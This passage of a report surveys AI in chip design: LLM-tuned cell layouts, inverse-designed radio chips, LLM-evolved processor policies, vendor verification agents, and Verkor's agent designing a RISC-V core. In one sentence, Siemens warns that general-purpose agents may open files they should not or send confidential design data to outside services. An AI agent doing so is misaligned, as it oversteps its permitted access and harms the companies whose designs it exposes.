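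Automated layout remained weak on complicated storage cells for some time. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), Nvidia researchers used a language model to adjust NVCell's instructions about which transistors to keep together. On a set of storage cells for an industrial 2 nm process, this made cells up to 19.4% smaller and produced 23.5% more clean layouts than the previous best method. These figures compare two programs, so they don't show how much human designers had missed.

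A company ports its library once for each new process and then uses it for every chip it builds on that process. It therefore saves the 80 person-months once per process, not once per chip.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. Shaped pieces of metal between their transistors filter signals, combine their power or pass them from one stage to the next. At tens of gigahertz, the exact shape of this metal determines how the circuit behaves. Engineers normally choose a familiar form, such as a spiral or a transformer, and adjust its dimensions with repeated electromagnetic simulations. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) points out that each additional dimension to adjust slows the search. The result also cannot be better than the chosen form allows.

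Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses inverse design, which starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a metal pattern that produces it. The group specifies this behaviour as scattering parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering at one connection comes out at another at each frequency. It divides the area available for metal into a grid of small squares, each either filled or empty. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows 2^400, or about 10^120, patterns. Fully simulating each candidate would be too slow, so the group trains a neural network on simulated examples to predict a new pattern's scattering parameters almost instantly. An evolutionary algorithm then alters and recombines patterns, keeping those whose predicted behaviour is closest to the target. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a journal paper from the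 group, describes designing the metal together with the rest of the circuit, so that the search targets the performance of the whole amplifier.

The group has manufactured and measured several of these chips, including a 2023 amplifier that covers 30 to 100 gigahertz. According to Sengupta's account, summarised in AInauten's *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine* (2026), the amplifier set records for bandwidth, output power and efficiency. Sengupta wrote that its layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures (quoted in Toohey, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, 2026). Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* makes a narrower claim than Toohey's headline, that some of the designs match or exceed conventional ones. It is hard to give a single percentage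 for the gain because amplifiers from different laboratories differ in frequency range and manufacturing process.

*Inverse Design with AI*, an anonymous set of notes on the project, says that many of the generated designs did not function correctly and compares them to the hallucinations of language models. This is a weak source, but the problem is likely, because a search that tries enough patterns will find some that the neural network wrongly rates as excellent. The best candidates therefore still need a full simulation before anyone pays to manufacture them.

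The method has since become faster and covers more of the circuit. The 2024 version did in hours what had taken skilled engineers weeks, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. In 2025 the group added reinforcement learning and reported amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz, in work that *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites. Sengupta now also uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators. Toohey reports that it can produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project with government and industry, led by Sengupta. *TACS-RF* (2026) presents a method in which AI agents use design tools to create modules for radio-frequency and millimetre-wave circuits.

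At the University of Southern California (USC), Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi get similar results without a neural network. Gruet (2026) describes their program in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. It starts from a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes one small square of metal at random. It then runs a full simulation and undoes the change if the circuit did not improve. The program can use up to seven layers of metal, and a single component can have 10^324 possible layouts. Chenna calculated that producing enough examples to train a neural network for such structures would take decades.

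The USC designs also exist as working chips, which Tower Semiconductor made with a standard process. They include power amplifiers that are more than 30% efficient and a low-noise amplifier for 5G and planned 6G frequencies. A design that took an expert team six months to a year now takes a few days to two weeks. Gruet adds that the Princeton work used a single layer of metal, which partly explains why the USC chips are smaller. More layers make manufacturing rules harder to satisfy, because a random change can cut a connection or leave a link between layers in a forbidden place. Chenna's program therefore allows only layouts that a factory can make.

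### Policies written by a language model

PrefixRL and the radio programs search among shapes or connections that people defined in advance. In *Agentic Architect*, Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos (2026) gave a language model more freedom. Their system improves three policies in a processor, each written as ordinary C++ code for a simulator. A cache replacement policy determines which data to discard when the cache is full. A branch predictor predicts which way a program will go at its next decision, so the processor can start work early. A prefetcher predicts which data the program will need soon and fetches it from memory.

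A person supplies a starting design, called the seed, and a way of scoring results. The language model then rewrites the code, the system compiles and simulates it, and the model sees the outcome before it tries again. For caches and prefetchers the score was

score = 10,000 × instructions per clock cycle − cache misses / 1,000

Each run had 100 rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6, a run on the cache policy cost $65. The speeds in the table are averages over 11 standard test programs, relative to a simple baseline that differs by row.

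| Policy | Seed, designed by people | Evolved version | Gain over seed | Storage (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | 1.056 | 1.062 | 0.6% | 168 → 783 |
| Branch prediction | 1.085 | 1.100 | 1.4% | 64 → 128 |
| Prefetching | 1.59 | 1.76 | 11% | 3 → 87 |

Blasberg and colleagues report the last two gains as 1.5% and 17%. These are differences in percentage points of the baseline's speed. Dividing the evolved version's speed by the seed's gives slightly smaller gains.

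The cache result comes closest to a test against the best human work, because the starting policy, Mockingjay, was the strongest in the comparison and drew on more than a decade of research. The evolved policy improved on it by 0.6% but needed 615 KB more storage to manage a cache of only 2 MB. An engineer could have used that extra memory to make the cache almost a third larger, and Blasberg and colleagues do not report how Mockingjay would perform with the same storage budget.

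The branch predictor's gain comes almost entirely from one Go-playing program, on which wrong guesses fell by 39%. On test programs that the search had not used, the average gain was 0.1%. The evolved code also includes the main ideas of two published predictors, which were not in the seed. Blasberg and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, but they note that the language model had been trained on the research literature. One of the two predictors, TAGE-SC-L, is among the strongest that people have designed, so beating the seed does not show that the new version would beat the best human design.

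The prefetcher is a clearer success. Its seed used one simple method, and the evolved version combines six. After every 256 memory accesses, it checks how well each method has performed and switches off the weak ones for a while. The search used only three of the 11 programs, yet the design did slightly better on the other eight. It is also smaller than Berti, one of the best human-designed prefetchers, at 87 KB against 103 KB.

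In all three cases, Blasberg and colleagues found that the individual parts were known techniques, but the rules for coordinating them were new. Starting the search for a cache policy from SHiP, a weaker and older design, limited its best result to 1.053, below that of unmodified Mockingjay. Prompts that listed published techniques led to slightly slower designs on average than prompts that only described the problem, and many of the complicated policies they encouraged took too long to simulate, but the best cache policy came from one of the longer prompts.

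### How far people were from the best design

There is evidence, including the QR-code chips, that human layouts are far from optimal for some kinds of circuit, but not for others. Radio engineers rely on a small stock of regular shapes because they can work out how those shapes behave. IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, states that "there is no reason to believe that this approach is optimal in any sense". Chips that process light have a similar history. Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* reports that an algorithm made three optical components up to 500 times smaller.

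There is much less room for improvement where many people have spent decades optimizing the measure that matters. Standard cells are the best example, since NVCell's layouts were usually the same width as those made by human designers. Cache replacement is another example.

The number of years that people have studied a circuit is a poor guide on its own to how much it can still be improved. It matters more whether they were free to use irregular designs and could easily measure the real results. Researchers had worked on adders for some sixty years, and PrefixRL still saved 12 to 20% of the area. Much of the earlier work had gone into regular structures or into searches guided by simple formulas, and in the 1960s and 1970s nobody could run synthesis half a million times.

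Some of the machine's advantage, though still useful, also comes from continuing to search after an engineer would have stopped. An engineer with five hours for a cell stops when the layout is good enough, and nobody knows what the same engineer would have found in five weeks.

These comparisons also give only a lower limit on how much adders can be improved. PrefixRL's designs may still be some distance from the best possible, which exhaustive search can find only for very small circuits. The gain for a whole chip is also smaller than the gain for one component. If adders took up 2% of a processor, making them 20% smaller would shrink the processor by 0.4%.

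### Search or creativity

All of these programs are creative if creativity means producing something new and useful, but their methods are easier to understand than their circuits. Chenna and Hashemi's program makes random changes and keeps the improvements. This is about the simplest kind of search, yet it produces circuits that an expert with nearly thirty years of experience could not have designed. An unfamiliar circuit is therefore not evidence that the program that designed it has unusual insight.

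People also defined the sets of designs that these programs searched. PrefixRL can find an unusual prefix adder, but not an adder that works on some other principle. Its search depends on the idea that carries can be merged in any grouping, which came from human mathematicians and engineers. Similarly, NVCell cannot change which transistors a cell contains. Once a designer has thought of a new principle, the programs are much better than people at finding good designs that use it.

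A language model that writes code is less confined. The model in *Agentic Architect* was free to invent a new way to predict branches, but it combined known ones. Agents that write the code of an entire processor, such as Architect Labs's Frostbite, have the same freedom. Sankaralingam argues that invention follows almost automatically once someone has stated the problem precisely. In 165 runs, language models received problems from published papers with the solutions removed. They produced a workable mechanism in 95% of runs, and in 32% it was exactly the published one. The models may have seen some of those papers in training, which would make the rediscoveries less impressive but would less easily explain the different but valid solutions in 64% of runs.

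If Sankaralingam is right, the scarce skill is choosing the problem. People still chose the problem in all these projects. They decided that adders should be small at a given speed, or that an amplifier should cover 30 to 100 gigahertz, and they decided how to measure success.

### Circuits nobody can explain

Chenna and Hashemi both told Gruet that they cannot yet explain why the metal shapes in the USC chips work so well. A simulator calculates the fields in these structures from well-tested equations, but there is no short explanation that would let an engineer predict, without a simulator, what happens when one part changes.

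This hardly matters for an adder, because an equivalence checker can prove that even a bizarre one gives the right sums. Engineers can then use it as confidently as a textbook adder.

A radio circuit has no such proof. Simulation and measurement cover only the conditions that someone thought to test, and a chip in use is also subject to other temperatures, small manufacturing variations and interference from neighbouring circuits. An engineer who understands how a spiral works knows which of these will affect it most. If nobody can explain how a pattern works, engineers can find this out only by testing each condition or including it in the search from the start.

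In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson, a British researcher, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure an FPGA to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit used very few of the chip's cells and no clock. Some cells had no logical connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed when Thompson removed them. The circuit relied on physical effects in that particular piece of silicon, and a circuit that does so may not work on another chip of the same model. Designs developed in a simulator avoid this problem because they can rely only on effects that the simulator models, but they may fail on a real chip because of effects that the simulator leaves out.

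Knowing how a circuit works also helps when it fails. If a conventional amplifier comes back from the factory with too little power at 60 gigahertz, its designer can usually identify a few parts that might be responsible and adjust them. When every square of metal in a pattern affects the others, the practical remedy is to correct the simulation and run the search again. That may be acceptable when a search takes minutes or days, but the factory still needs months to make the next version.

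Engineers also learn much less from a single good layout for one frequency than from a general principle. The merging of carries, for example, applies to adders of any size and manufacturing process, and to several other circuits. But engineers can sometimes understand an unfamiliar design afterwards. *Agentic Architect* presents a branch predictor in about 1,100 lines of readable code, and traces its improvement on the Go program to each branch's own recent history, which the seed design made little use of.

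## Agents inside commercial design tools

PrefixRL and the radio programs each search for one kind of circuit. Most engineers at a chip company do broader work, taking complete designs through testing and layout with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three largest vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) tools. In 2026 all three introduced agents that run this software. The vendors advertise speed-ups of up to 50 times on particular tasks, but most of these figures lack a clear baseline. A rough calculation gives a speed-up of two or three times for a whole design team.

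### What the vendors sell

Cadence bought a start-up called ChipStack in November 2025 and launched the ChipStack AI Super Agent three months later. Cadence (2026) says the product is for the early part of a project, where it writes RTL and testbenches, plans and runs tests, and fixes what fails. SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack ‘Super Agent’ system for chip design and verification* (2026) explains that it consists of separate agents for designing blocks, verifying them, joining them into a full chip and debugging. The agents share a "mental model", a structured description of the whole design that the system builds from specifications, diagrams and recordings of signals. Without it, an agent fixing one block could easily break an assumption that another block relies on.

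Cadence has since added three more products. InnoStack covers digital implementation, which turns RTL into a layout, and ViraStack covers analogue and custom circuits. AuraStack, announced in July 2026, designs circuit boards and the packages that join several chips, and coordinates the analysis of heat, power and signals. These details come from Burke (2026), *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, an industry analyst's comparison of the three vendors.

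Siemens (2026) launched the Fuse EDA AI Agent in March. Its supervisor agent splits each job among worker agents, which run tools from Siemens or other companies through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Siemens divides the work because a full set of design tools has too many commands and reports for one model to keep track of, and an overloaded model starts to make things up. Companies can also write playbooks of their own procedures for the agents to follow. For verification, Fuse uses Siemens's Questa One Agentic Toolkit, which helps write testbenches and find faults.

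Synopsys's system consists of agents, called AgentEngineer, and a harness, called Autopilot, that gives them memory, instructions, access controls and a way to coordinate. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* describes "long-horizon" agents that run a complete workflow, such as verification, and smaller agents that do single tasks within it. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that there are seven specialised agents and that Synopsys plans general availability by the end of 2026.

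Two days after presenting Autopilot in September 2026, Synopsys announced a partnership with OpenAI. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* reports that the companies plan to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to run Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. Existing agents mostly connect a general-purpose model to design tools. The companies will sell GPT-Synopsys together and share the revenue. In July, Burke had wondered whether AI laboratories would test the vendors' hold on the market by connecting their own coding agents directly to design tools. OpenAI has instead chosen to license Synopsys's tools.

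Start-ups are also competing with the vendors. Cognichip, which launched publicly in 2025 with $33 million in funding, is building its own AI model for chip design. The company aims to halve development time and cut costs by three quarters, but these are targets and not results from finished chips.

### Closing coverage, step by step

Coverage is the share of a design's important behaviours that the tests have exercised. Engineers list situations that must occur in simulation at least once, and "closing" coverage means reaching the agreed share of that list, often close to 100%. They need a list because they cannot test everything. Matt Graham of Cadence described the problem to SiliconANGLE as "Double the gate count, square the state space". A design with n bits of storage has 2^n possible states, so doubling the bits squares that number.

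Suppose an agent has to verify a queue that holds up to 16 numbers passing from one part of a chip to another. The steps below follow SiliconANGLE's description of the ChipStack workflow, but the fault is invented.

1. **Plan.** The agent reads the specification and lists 40 situations to test, such as a read from an empty queue. An engineer checks the list.
2. **Testbench.** The agent writes a program that sends numbers into the queue and checks that they come out in the same order. The program writes at random in a quarter of the clock cycles and tries to read in half of them.
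3. **Simulation.** After a million cycles the simulator reports that 37 of the 40 situations have occurred, so coverage is 92.5%. The other three all need a full queue, and this traffic empties the queue faster than it fills it. A read and a write in the same cycle while the queue is full would happen by chance only about once in 400 million cycles. The agent therefore writes a test that fills the queue first and then does both at once.
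4. **Failure.** The number written in that cycle never comes out.
5. **Diagnosis.** The agent follows the signals back and finds that the queue accepts a number only if `write && !full`, meaning that there is a write and the queue is not full. The queue still counts as full in that cycle, although the read is about to free a place. The specification requires the queue to accept a number "when there is room", so either the design or the test could be wrong. The agent asks an engineer, who decides that the queue should accept it.
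6. **Fix.** The agent changes the condition to `write && (!full || read)`, which also allows a write to a full queue if there is a read in the same cycle.
7. **Rerun.** All the tests pass and coverage reaches 100%. The new condition adds logic to a signal's path, so the timing tool has to check the design again as well.

Scripts could already run simulations and count the situations they covered. Agents can also do the work between those steps, mainly writing tests for rare cases and working out why a test failed. A large chip has thousands of these cases and failures, and agents can work on many of them at once.

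Synopsys's verification agent runs a similar loop. Synopsys (2026) describes an orchestrator that derives goals from the specification and the design, then directs specialised agents through the work from test planning to coverage closure. Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer* mentions configurable checkpoints, so engineers decide where the loop stops for approval. For example, a team might let agents change testbenches freely but require approval for every change to the RTL.

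### Why the older tools still decide

In this example, the simulator provided the final check on whether the queue worked, not the agent. The same is true across the vendors' products, where the new agents "all answer to older tools" (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*).

A simulator gives the same answer each time it runs the same test, while a language model may not. Chip factories also supply their rules and electrical models for use with established signoff tools, and no factory would rely on an agent alone to confirm that two wires are far enough apart. Siemens markets its agents mainly as "self-verifying" because they keep checking their decisions against conventional tools. Burke considers this the most credible answer to engineers who distrust claims of autonomy.

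The vendors also have a commercial reason to keep agents dependent on their existing tools. An agent that tries hundreds of versions of a design runs the simulator hundreds of times, so customers need more licences and computing time. Synopsys gives its own agents privileged access to its tools, which a rival's agent would not have, and says this makes its agents faster and cheaper to run.

However, if the agent had left a simultaneous read and write off its list, coverage would have reached 100% with the fault still in the queue. Engineers with little time for review should therefore check the test plan and the specification before the agent's code.

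### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

All three vendors build on Nvidia's software. Its Nemotron models are open, so a chip company can run them on its own computers and adapt them to its own designs. OpenShell is a controlled environment that limits what agents running in it can reach. Nvidia also provides code libraries that let design tools run calculations on graphics processors (GPUs).

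These libraries speed up the checks that agents wait for. Synopsys says its PrimeSim program simulates analogue circuits up to 18 times faster with Nvidia GPUs than on conventional processors alone. Agents working on coverage closure will gain much less, because that work depends mostly on digital simulation, which usually runs on conventional processors. Nvidia offers its Vera processor for this work, and Burke reports that Nvidia's early internal tests found speedups of up to 1.5 times on Synopsys's simulator and Cadence's formal verification tool.

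Nvidia owns a $2 billion stake in Synopsys, bought in December 2025. Their partnership includes moving more of Synopsys's software to Nvidia's libraries, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA and Synopsys Announce Strategic Partnership to Revolutionize Engineering and Design*. Nvidia is also a customer. In October 2025 it was testing AgentEngineer for formal verification (Synopsys, 2025), and it uses Siemens's Fuse software and has early access to ChipStack.

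Burke argues that chipmakers' needs are driving the move to agents more than vendors' marketing is. Nvidia has a reason to want faster design, but it also profits when other companies buy hardware to run agents, so its praise is weak evidence that the products work. An assessment from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, would be more independent. Synopsys (2026) says AMD is evaluating Synopsys's agents on Microsoft's Discovery platform, but AMD has not yet reported any results.

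### Levels of autonomy

Like Zang and colleagues, Synopsys borrows its levels of autonomy from self-driving cars, but it defines five of its own. Level 1 is an assistant that answers questions or writes code on request. Ghazi (2025), in *How AgentEngineer Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, a post by the company's chief executive, gives the others:

- **Level 2:** one agent carries out a single step.
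- **Level 3:** several agents together carry out a complex task.
- **Level 4:** the agents change the sequence of steps as they learn from results.
- **Level 5:** the agents make the decisions, and engineers check them.

Even at level 5, engineers state the requirements and monitor progress at set checkpoints. Ghazi writes that people "will and must always be in the loop".

Cadence also has five levels but defines them differently. In its *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025), level 1 is learned optimisers, level 2 is conversational assistants, and level 3 is models that reason through a problem in stages. At level 4, agents work across several tools. At level 5, they coordinate the whole design and write the RTL, timing constraints and testbenches themselves. ChipStack already writes RTL and testbenches, which is part of what Cadence placed at level 5. Synopsys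 would classify writing the same code under an engineer's direction as level 2 or 3.

The verification agent Synopsys showed in July 2026 uses several agents, which meets the definition of level 3. It also chooses its next step based on its test results, which is at least part of level 4. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Synopsys claims level 4 in its product literature. Synopsys calls its verification workflow "fully autonomous", but none of the vendors has shown a level 5 product that designs a whole chip. Graham told SiliconANGLE that fully autonomous chip design was a "moonshot" and that Cadence was taking the first steps towards it.

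### What the speed-up figures measure

Cadence, Synopsys and their customers have published figures, mostly in press releases. The earliest in the table, from Synopsys (2025), is for an assistant that came before the agents.

| Source of the figure | Task | Reported gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Writing designs and testbenches, planning tests, debugging | Up to 10 times the productivity | Not given |
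| Altera, a maker of FPGAs | Verification "in some areas" | About 10 times less effort | Not given |
| Tenstorrent, a maker of AI chips | Formal verification of three blocks | Up to 4 times less time | Not described |
| Synopsys | Verification, from test plan to closed coverage | Up to 50 times faster | Workflows without its agents |
| Synopsys | Debugging | 25 to 40% less time | Not given |
| Synopsys | Analogue design | Up to 3 times the productivity | Not given |
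| Unnamed customer of Synopsys | Work of early-career engineers | 35% more productivity | Not given |

Tenstorrent's result is the most informative because the company named the method, the number of blocks and the length of the trial (three months). Even so, "up to" 4 times refers to the best case, and Tenstorrent did not publish the other two results. Nvidia's account of NVCell gives a much clearer baseline than any in the table, because it compares one night of computing with 80 person-months of work on the same cell library.

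The largest figure, a 50-fold gain, comes from Synopsys's own demonstration. Synopsys gives the baseline as "traditional verification workflows" but does not state the size of the design or the number of engineers. It also says agents turned weeks of manual labour into hours of work, so it may be comparing people's working hours with a computer's running time. The accompanying 20% gain in coverage is also unclear. Starting from 75%, for example, it could mean a rise to 90% (20% in relative terms) or to 95% (20 percentage points). In September Synopsys listed the 50-fold gain again among results "by market leaders", but Burke's request in July for named customers and audited baselines still applies.

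Synopsys's figure for debugging is far smaller, a 40% cut in time, which makes debugging about 1.7 times faster. Even if debugging took half of all verification time and everything else became instantaneous, verification would be only 3.3 times faster. The two figures must therefore come from very different designs, tasks or ways of measuring. Synopsys's figure is a better guide to what a customer can expect because it comes from early evaluations, not a prepared demonstration.

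A footnote in Synopsys's announcement attributes the threefold gain in analogue design to a layout tool that the agents use. The announcement gives no separate figure for the agents.

The remaining endorsements are harder to use as evidence of a speed-up. Qualcomm reported "encouraging" early results from ChipStack but gave no number. Burke notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has endorsed ChipStack, and in Synopsys's announcement one of Huang's managers spoke of shrinking development cycles "from weeks to hours". Neither statement measures how much work Nvidia's own designers get done. Siemens launched Fuse without any speed-up figure. Cadence also mentions more than 1,000 tape-outs, but these used its older optimisers and assistants, which ChipStack can now call on.

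### From faster tasks to effective designers

Cadence's own figures for AuraStack show how differently a task and a whole project can speed up. The company claims design workflows up to 15 times faster but a time to market only up to 2 times faster. If both numbers came from the same project, Amdahl's law would give the share of the original time that the agents speed up:

p = (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/15) = 0.54

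The other 46% of the schedule would not change at all.

The same method gives an estimate of effective designers. Suppose a team of 100 divides its hours as in the table below, and agents speed up each kind of work by the factor shown. The factors for RTL and physical design are assumptions, since no vendor has published a well-documented figure for either. The verification factor is slightly below Tenstorrent's best case.

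| Work | Share of hours before | Times faster | Hours left, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 50% | 3 | 16.7% |
| RTL | 20% | 4 | 5.0% |
| Physical design | 20% | 5 | 4.0% |
| Architecture | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| Total | 100% | 2.8 | 35.7% |

The same work now takes 35.7% of the hours, so 100 engineers do as much as 100 / 0.357 = 280 unaided ones.

The result hardly depends on verification's exact share. If the other kinds of work keep their proportions, the team counts as 279 effective designers with Youngman and colleagues' estimate of 47%, and as 284 with Zang and colleagues' 60%. The speed of verification matters far more:

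- At the pace of Synopsys's early debugging results, applied generously to all of verification, the team is worth between 177 and 204 engineers.
- At Altera's factor of 10, it is worth 417.
- At Synopsys's factor of 50, it is worth 500.

Even instant verification would bring the total only to 526, because architecture and the other tasks would still take 19% of the original hours.

The calculation also leaves out the time people spend writing instructions for the agents and reviewing what they produce. If this equals 10% of the team's original hours, the figure falls from 280 to 219. Synopsys' *AI in Engineering* quotes Shankar Krishnamoorthy, an executive at the company, as saying that engineers must change "from being chefs to being good food critics". People can't review work much faster just because agents produce more of it. Verkor, a start-up whose agents design processors, has already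 found human review to be a bottleneck.

The figure of 280 also holds only if any engineer can do any job. Before agents, architecture took ten of the 100 engineers. With agents, it takes 28% of the remaining hours, so a team of 100 would need 28 architects to reach its full output. If the company still has only ten, it cannot take on projects any faster than before, but it could complete the same projects with about 36 people. For a company short of senior staff, agents may therefore reduce the number of engineers per chip more than they increase the number of chips.

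Ghazi says companies can use the gain to finish sooner, design more products, or design more complicated chips with the same staff. A company that chose the third option could have 280 effective designers and still release its next chip on the usual date.

### Confidential designs and patents

A chip's RTL is among its owner's most valuable secrets, and an agent needs to read much of it. Siemens warns that general-purpose agents may open files they should not, or send design data to outside services. Siemens's own system can run on a network with no outside connection, and it logs what the agents do. Tenstorrent ran ChipStack's language model on its own hardware when it tried the tool.

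GPT-Synopsys, by contrast, will run on OpenAI's computers. The companies promise to encrypt customers' data and not to train the model on it, and customers can control how long the service keeps their data. Chip companies will have to weigh this service against running a model in-house, which keeps the design on their own machines but usually means settling for a weaker model. Layouts and timing reports can also contain confidential details of the factory's manufacturing process, so a chip company may need the factory's consent before sending them to an outside service.

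Agents also raise two patent problems, the first of which is ownership. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor. The US patent office has since instructed its examiners to treat AI as a tool and ask whether a person conceived the invention. An engineer who worked out a new kind of queue and had an agent write the code should have little difficulty showing this, but one who asked for "a faster queue" and received an unfamiliar circuit may struggle, and the company could lose the right to a patent.

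The other problem is that an agent may reproduce someone else's invention. Language models learn from published papers and patents, and the branch predictor in *Agentic Architect* contained the main ideas of two published designs that were not in its starting code. Designing the same circuit independently is no defence against patent infringement. Simulators only test whether a circuit works, so a company needs patent lawyers and a search of existing patents to check whether it can legally sell the design.

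### Junior engineers

Cadence presents ChipStack as a junior engineer who works under a senior one. This suits customers that lack experienced staff. Paul Cunningham, who leads the product's research and development, says they face a "significant senior deficit". But senior engineers learned much of what they know by doing junior work. Someone who has spent months tracing failed tests to faulty lines of RTL knows where designs tend to go wrong, and needs that knowledge to judge an agent's test plan. If companies hire fewer beginners because agents can trace the failures, in ten years they will have fewer people who can review the agents' work.

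Agents might also help beginners learn faster. A new engineer can ask an assistant why a signal changed at the wrong moment instead of waiting for a busy colleague. Synopsys's unnamed customer reported a 35% gain in productivity among early-career staff, but that figure measures how much they produced with the assistant's help. To learn whether they had become better engineers, the customer would need a different test, such as asking them to find a fault without the assistant.

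## Verkor's Design Conductor and what individuals have repeated

The agents that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell do parts of a design team's work. Design Conductor, an agent system from the start-up Verkor, handles the whole process from specification to layout. It designed a small processor in 12 hours in December 2025, and a newer version designed an accelerator for language models in about 80 hours the following spring. Individuals soon did similar work with ordinary subscriptions. One researcher designed a comparable processor with about $10 worth of model usage, and another directed five agents to create a design that was partly proved correct and included in a shared manufacturing run. None of these designs exists as a finished chip yet.

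### A processor from 219 words

Apart from manuals and tools, the agent's only input was a 219-word document, which *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reproduces. It specified a 32-bit processor core called VerCore that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build processors for. The core had to handle the basic instructions and multiplication in a five-stage pipeline. Such a pipeline can work on five instructions at once, fetching one from memory while it decodes a second, does the arithmetic for a third, accesses memory for a fourth and writes the result of a fifth.

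The document called for a core that would average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, run at 1.6 GHz, and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a small benchmark program. It also specified OpenROAD and the academic ASAP7 kit for the layout, and Spike, a RISC-V simulator, as the reference for correct behaviour.

Verkor keeps most of its harness secret. In outline, the harness runs many language-model sessions in parallel, stores the requirements and facts about the code in a shared memory, and uses a separate module to control how much each session has to read. The sessions mostly need only tools to run commands, edit files and start sub-agents.

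The agent first wrote a design proposal that laid out each stage, the signals between stages and the rules for when an instruction must wait. It then reviewed its own proposal. For the multiplier, a sub-agent worked through seven situations, such as a multiplication followed by an addition that needs its result, one clock cycle at a time. It found two major and three minor concerns but no critical problems, and approved the design.

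Next the agent wrote the RTL one module at a time, giving each its own testbench and moving on only when the module passed. Finally, it ran whole programs, including CoreMark, on the simulated processor and compared register values and memory accesses with those from Spike. This was the most independent check because other people had written Spike.

### The jump that left an instruction behind

One of these comparisons failed at write number 3. According to Spike, register x2 should have received the hexadecimal value 3224, but the simulated processor wrote 300c to register x5.

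The agent converted the simulator's recording into a table of 26 rows and 403 signals and searched it with Python scripts. It also decoded the test program and found a jump at address 2008 that leads to address 2020. The instructions at 200c and 2010, just after the jump, should therefore never run. A pipelined processor fetches them anyway, because it starts on the next instructions before it has worked out where the jump goes. It then has to discard them, which engineers call flushing the pipeline. The trace showed that this had not happened:

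| Simulation time | Event |
|---|---|
| 85,000 | The jump reaches the arithmetic stage. The signal `branch_taken` turns on, with the correct target, 2020 |
| 95,000 | The instruction from 200c reaches the arithmetic stage, although the processor should have discarded it |
| 115,000 | That instruction writes 300c to x5 |

The agent concluded that the processor detected the jump correctly but failed to flush the stray instruction. The wrong value, 300c, fits this diagnosis because that instruction adds a constant (1000) to its own address (200c), and 200c + 1000 = 300c in hexadecimal.

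Krishna and colleagues leave the corrected code out of their paper, but the design proposal had already specified the right behaviour. A jump should turn the instructions behind it into "bubbles", empty slots that change nothing. Each stage has a valid bit that marks whether its instruction counts, so a repair could take one line:

`if (branch_taken) begin valid_id <= 0; valid_ex <= 0; end`

At the next clock tick, this cancels both instructions behind the jump. The agent's routine was then to rerun the test and look for the next difference from Spike. The agent found the mistake without anyone telling it where to look, though such mistakes are common in a first pipeline and an experienced engineer would probably have found it quickly.

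### Closing timing

Once every program matched Spike, the agent read the timing reports and changed the RTL to make the core faster. One choice was when to compare the two values that decide a branch, an instruction that jumps only if some condition holds. Comparing them early loses one cycle on each taken branch and comparing them later loses two, but the early comparison adds gates to a path that is already slow. If one instruction in eight is a taken branch and the core otherwise averages 1.1 cycles per instruction, a one-cycle loss gives 1.1 + 0.125 = 1.225 cycles per instruction and a two-cycle loss gives 1.35. The early comparison therefore makes the core faster unless it lowers the clock frequency by more than about 9%.

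The agent carried both versions through to a finished layout, found that the clock speed was acceptable with the early comparison, and kept that version. An engineer would rarely lay out a whole core twice to answer one question. The agent also built a multiplier from two textbook techniques: Booth recoding, which roughly halves the number of partial products to add, and a Wallace tree, which adds them in parallel. On its own, the multiplier could run at 2.57 GHz.

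Verkor stopped the run after a set amount of model usage. The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the specified 1.6 GHz, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this score with that of an Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop chip they date to mid-2011. The comparison holds only for CoreMark. VerCore has no caches of its own and ran with a simulated cache in place of real memory. The paper's title calls the core "Linux-capable", and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* explains that it can run a variant of uCLinux, a version of Linux for simple processors, in simulation.

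The same article compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months a commercial chip takes, though it adds that VerCore is far simpler. A chip designer commented below the article that a core of this size is a job for one or two people. That is a fairer baseline, and it means Verkor extrapolates a long way from a small job when it forecasts three to six months for the most complex chips.

Verkor believes that VerCore was the first complete processor an autonomous agent took from specification to GDSII. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes an earlier AI-designed RISC-V processor, Enlightenment-1, which a program derived in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs, without a language model. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 80486SX, so Tom's Hardware is wrong that no AI-designed chip exists in silicon.

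### Where the agent went wrong

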